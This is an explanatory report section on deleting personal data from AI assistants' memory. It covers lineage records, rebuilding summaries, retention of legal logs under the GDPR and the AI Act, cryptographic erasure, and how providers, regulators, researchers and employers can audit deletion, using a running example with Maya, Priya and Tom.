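To delete everything that came from a source, a system needs complete lineage records, which show what each item was made from. In their survey of privacy in personal agents, Lin and colleagues removed half of these records from eight small memory stores. The system then failed to find 36.9% of the items that came from the source when the missing records were chosen at random, and 79.0% when they were missing in continuous stretches.

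Continuous gaps are the more realistic problem. They could occur if logging failed for a week, or if a provider started recording lineage months after launching the memory feature. The figures measure which items the system could trace, not how many secrets it then revealed.

Complete records can lead a system to delete too much, because one source can contribute to almost everything it stores. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues built 24 small stores, deleted a source and let the system add five new items. When they deleted only the source, its text remained in one of the 24 stores, and the system could still recall an unrelated fact in 16. Deleting the source and everything connected to it removed its text from every store, but also removed the unrelated fact from all 24, because every original record was connected to the source. When they rebuilt the stores as if the source had never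 existed, none contained its text and 22 kept the unrelated fact.

Rebuilding is the best option for Maya because it would remove Priya's appointment from the weekly profile without losing Tom's allergy. But the system can rebuild a summary only if it still has the other sources. Chronicle deletes its recordings after six hours, which protects bystanders but means that by the next day it could only edit or delete a summary, not rebuild it.

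Many memory designs don't keep the necessary records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 66 dealt with forgetting, 88 with auditing, and 27 with undoing the effects of a bad memory. It also reports a small test with 15 requirements, such as recording a deletion and noticing that someone had withdrawn a permission. A reference program built for the purpose met all 15. Three systems that stored the original text met 7. Two that extracted short facts met only 3 and 4, because the extraction discarded the links and permissions attached to the text.

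The test was a pilot and mostly used one small model, so it doesn't rank commercial products. But it does show that storing less about bystanders can make deletion harder. A short fact such as "Priya is busy on Wednesday" exposes less than the full calendar entry, but if the system drops the link to the entry, it can't find the fact when Priya asks for deletion. Developers should keep the link when they shorten the note.

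### When a log has to stay

Even a complete deletion from memory can leave a copy in the provider's logs. The provider may need those logs to investigate misuse or defend against a legal claim, and a court can order it to keep them. The GDPR's right to erasure makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The EU's AI Act also requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems, which include some systems for allocating work, to be kept for at least six months.

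The conflict is greatest when the log is designed to be permanent. Ding and colleagues describe audit ledgers that nobody can alter. This makes the ledgers good evidence of what an agent did, but it also means a provider can't remove Priya's appointment from one. The simplest solution is to leave personal details out of the permanent log, as with the log of dropped items. The permanent log can instead point to the calendar entry in a separate store, where the provider can delete the entry.

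Another solution is *cryptographic erasure*, the approach in *Forget the Lineage*. This generally means encrypting the data and later destroying the key, so that any remaining copies are unreadable. It helps with backups, which are hard to edit one item at a time. But it works only if the system also destroys the keys to the summaries and other derived copies, and it can't help while the provider has a legal duty to keep the content readable.

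A provider that has to keep a log should restrict access to it, delete it when the duty ends and tell users about it. Saying "Deleted from memory; a security copy remains until March 3" is more honest than saying "deleted". An auditor can check that the assistant has no access to that copy and that the copy is gone on March 4. The auditor should also repeat the deletion test after the provider restores a backup, since the restore could bring the note back.

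No deletion reaches what the assistant has already sent. If it told the restaurant about Tom's allergy, the restaurant has its own record.

### Who can run these audits

**Providers** can check the most, because they can inspect the hidden profiles, search indexes and logs, and run thousands of planted-record tests before each release. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, so they should publish the number of trials, the kinds of material tested and the error rates of their labelers. Others can then judge a claim such as "no details retained".

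**Regulators** can verify such claims. Article 58 of the GDPR lets European data protection authorities carry out audits, demand information and obtain access to a company's equipment. The EDPB's yearly joint enforcement action for 2025 was on the right to erasure. National authorities examined how organizations in many sectors handle deletion requests, but the action was not specifically about AI memory. For an assistant, checking the request procedure would not be enough, because a company can answer every request on time and still keep the summaries. A regulator could also run a deletion test on its own accounts and compare the results with the provider's internal records.

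Researchers can plant records through ordinary accounts to test what an assistant keeps and whether deletion works, without the provider's permission. They can also collect data exports that users donate. They usually can't see everything an assistant has stored, so they can more easily prove that it kept something than that it kept nothing.

**Employers** can test an assistant before giving it to their staff. They should test it with invented colleagues rather than read the memories it stores for real employees. A content audit at Maya's company could reveal Priya's appointment and the resignation planned for March to the personnel department, which is the kind of exposure the audit is supposed to prevent.
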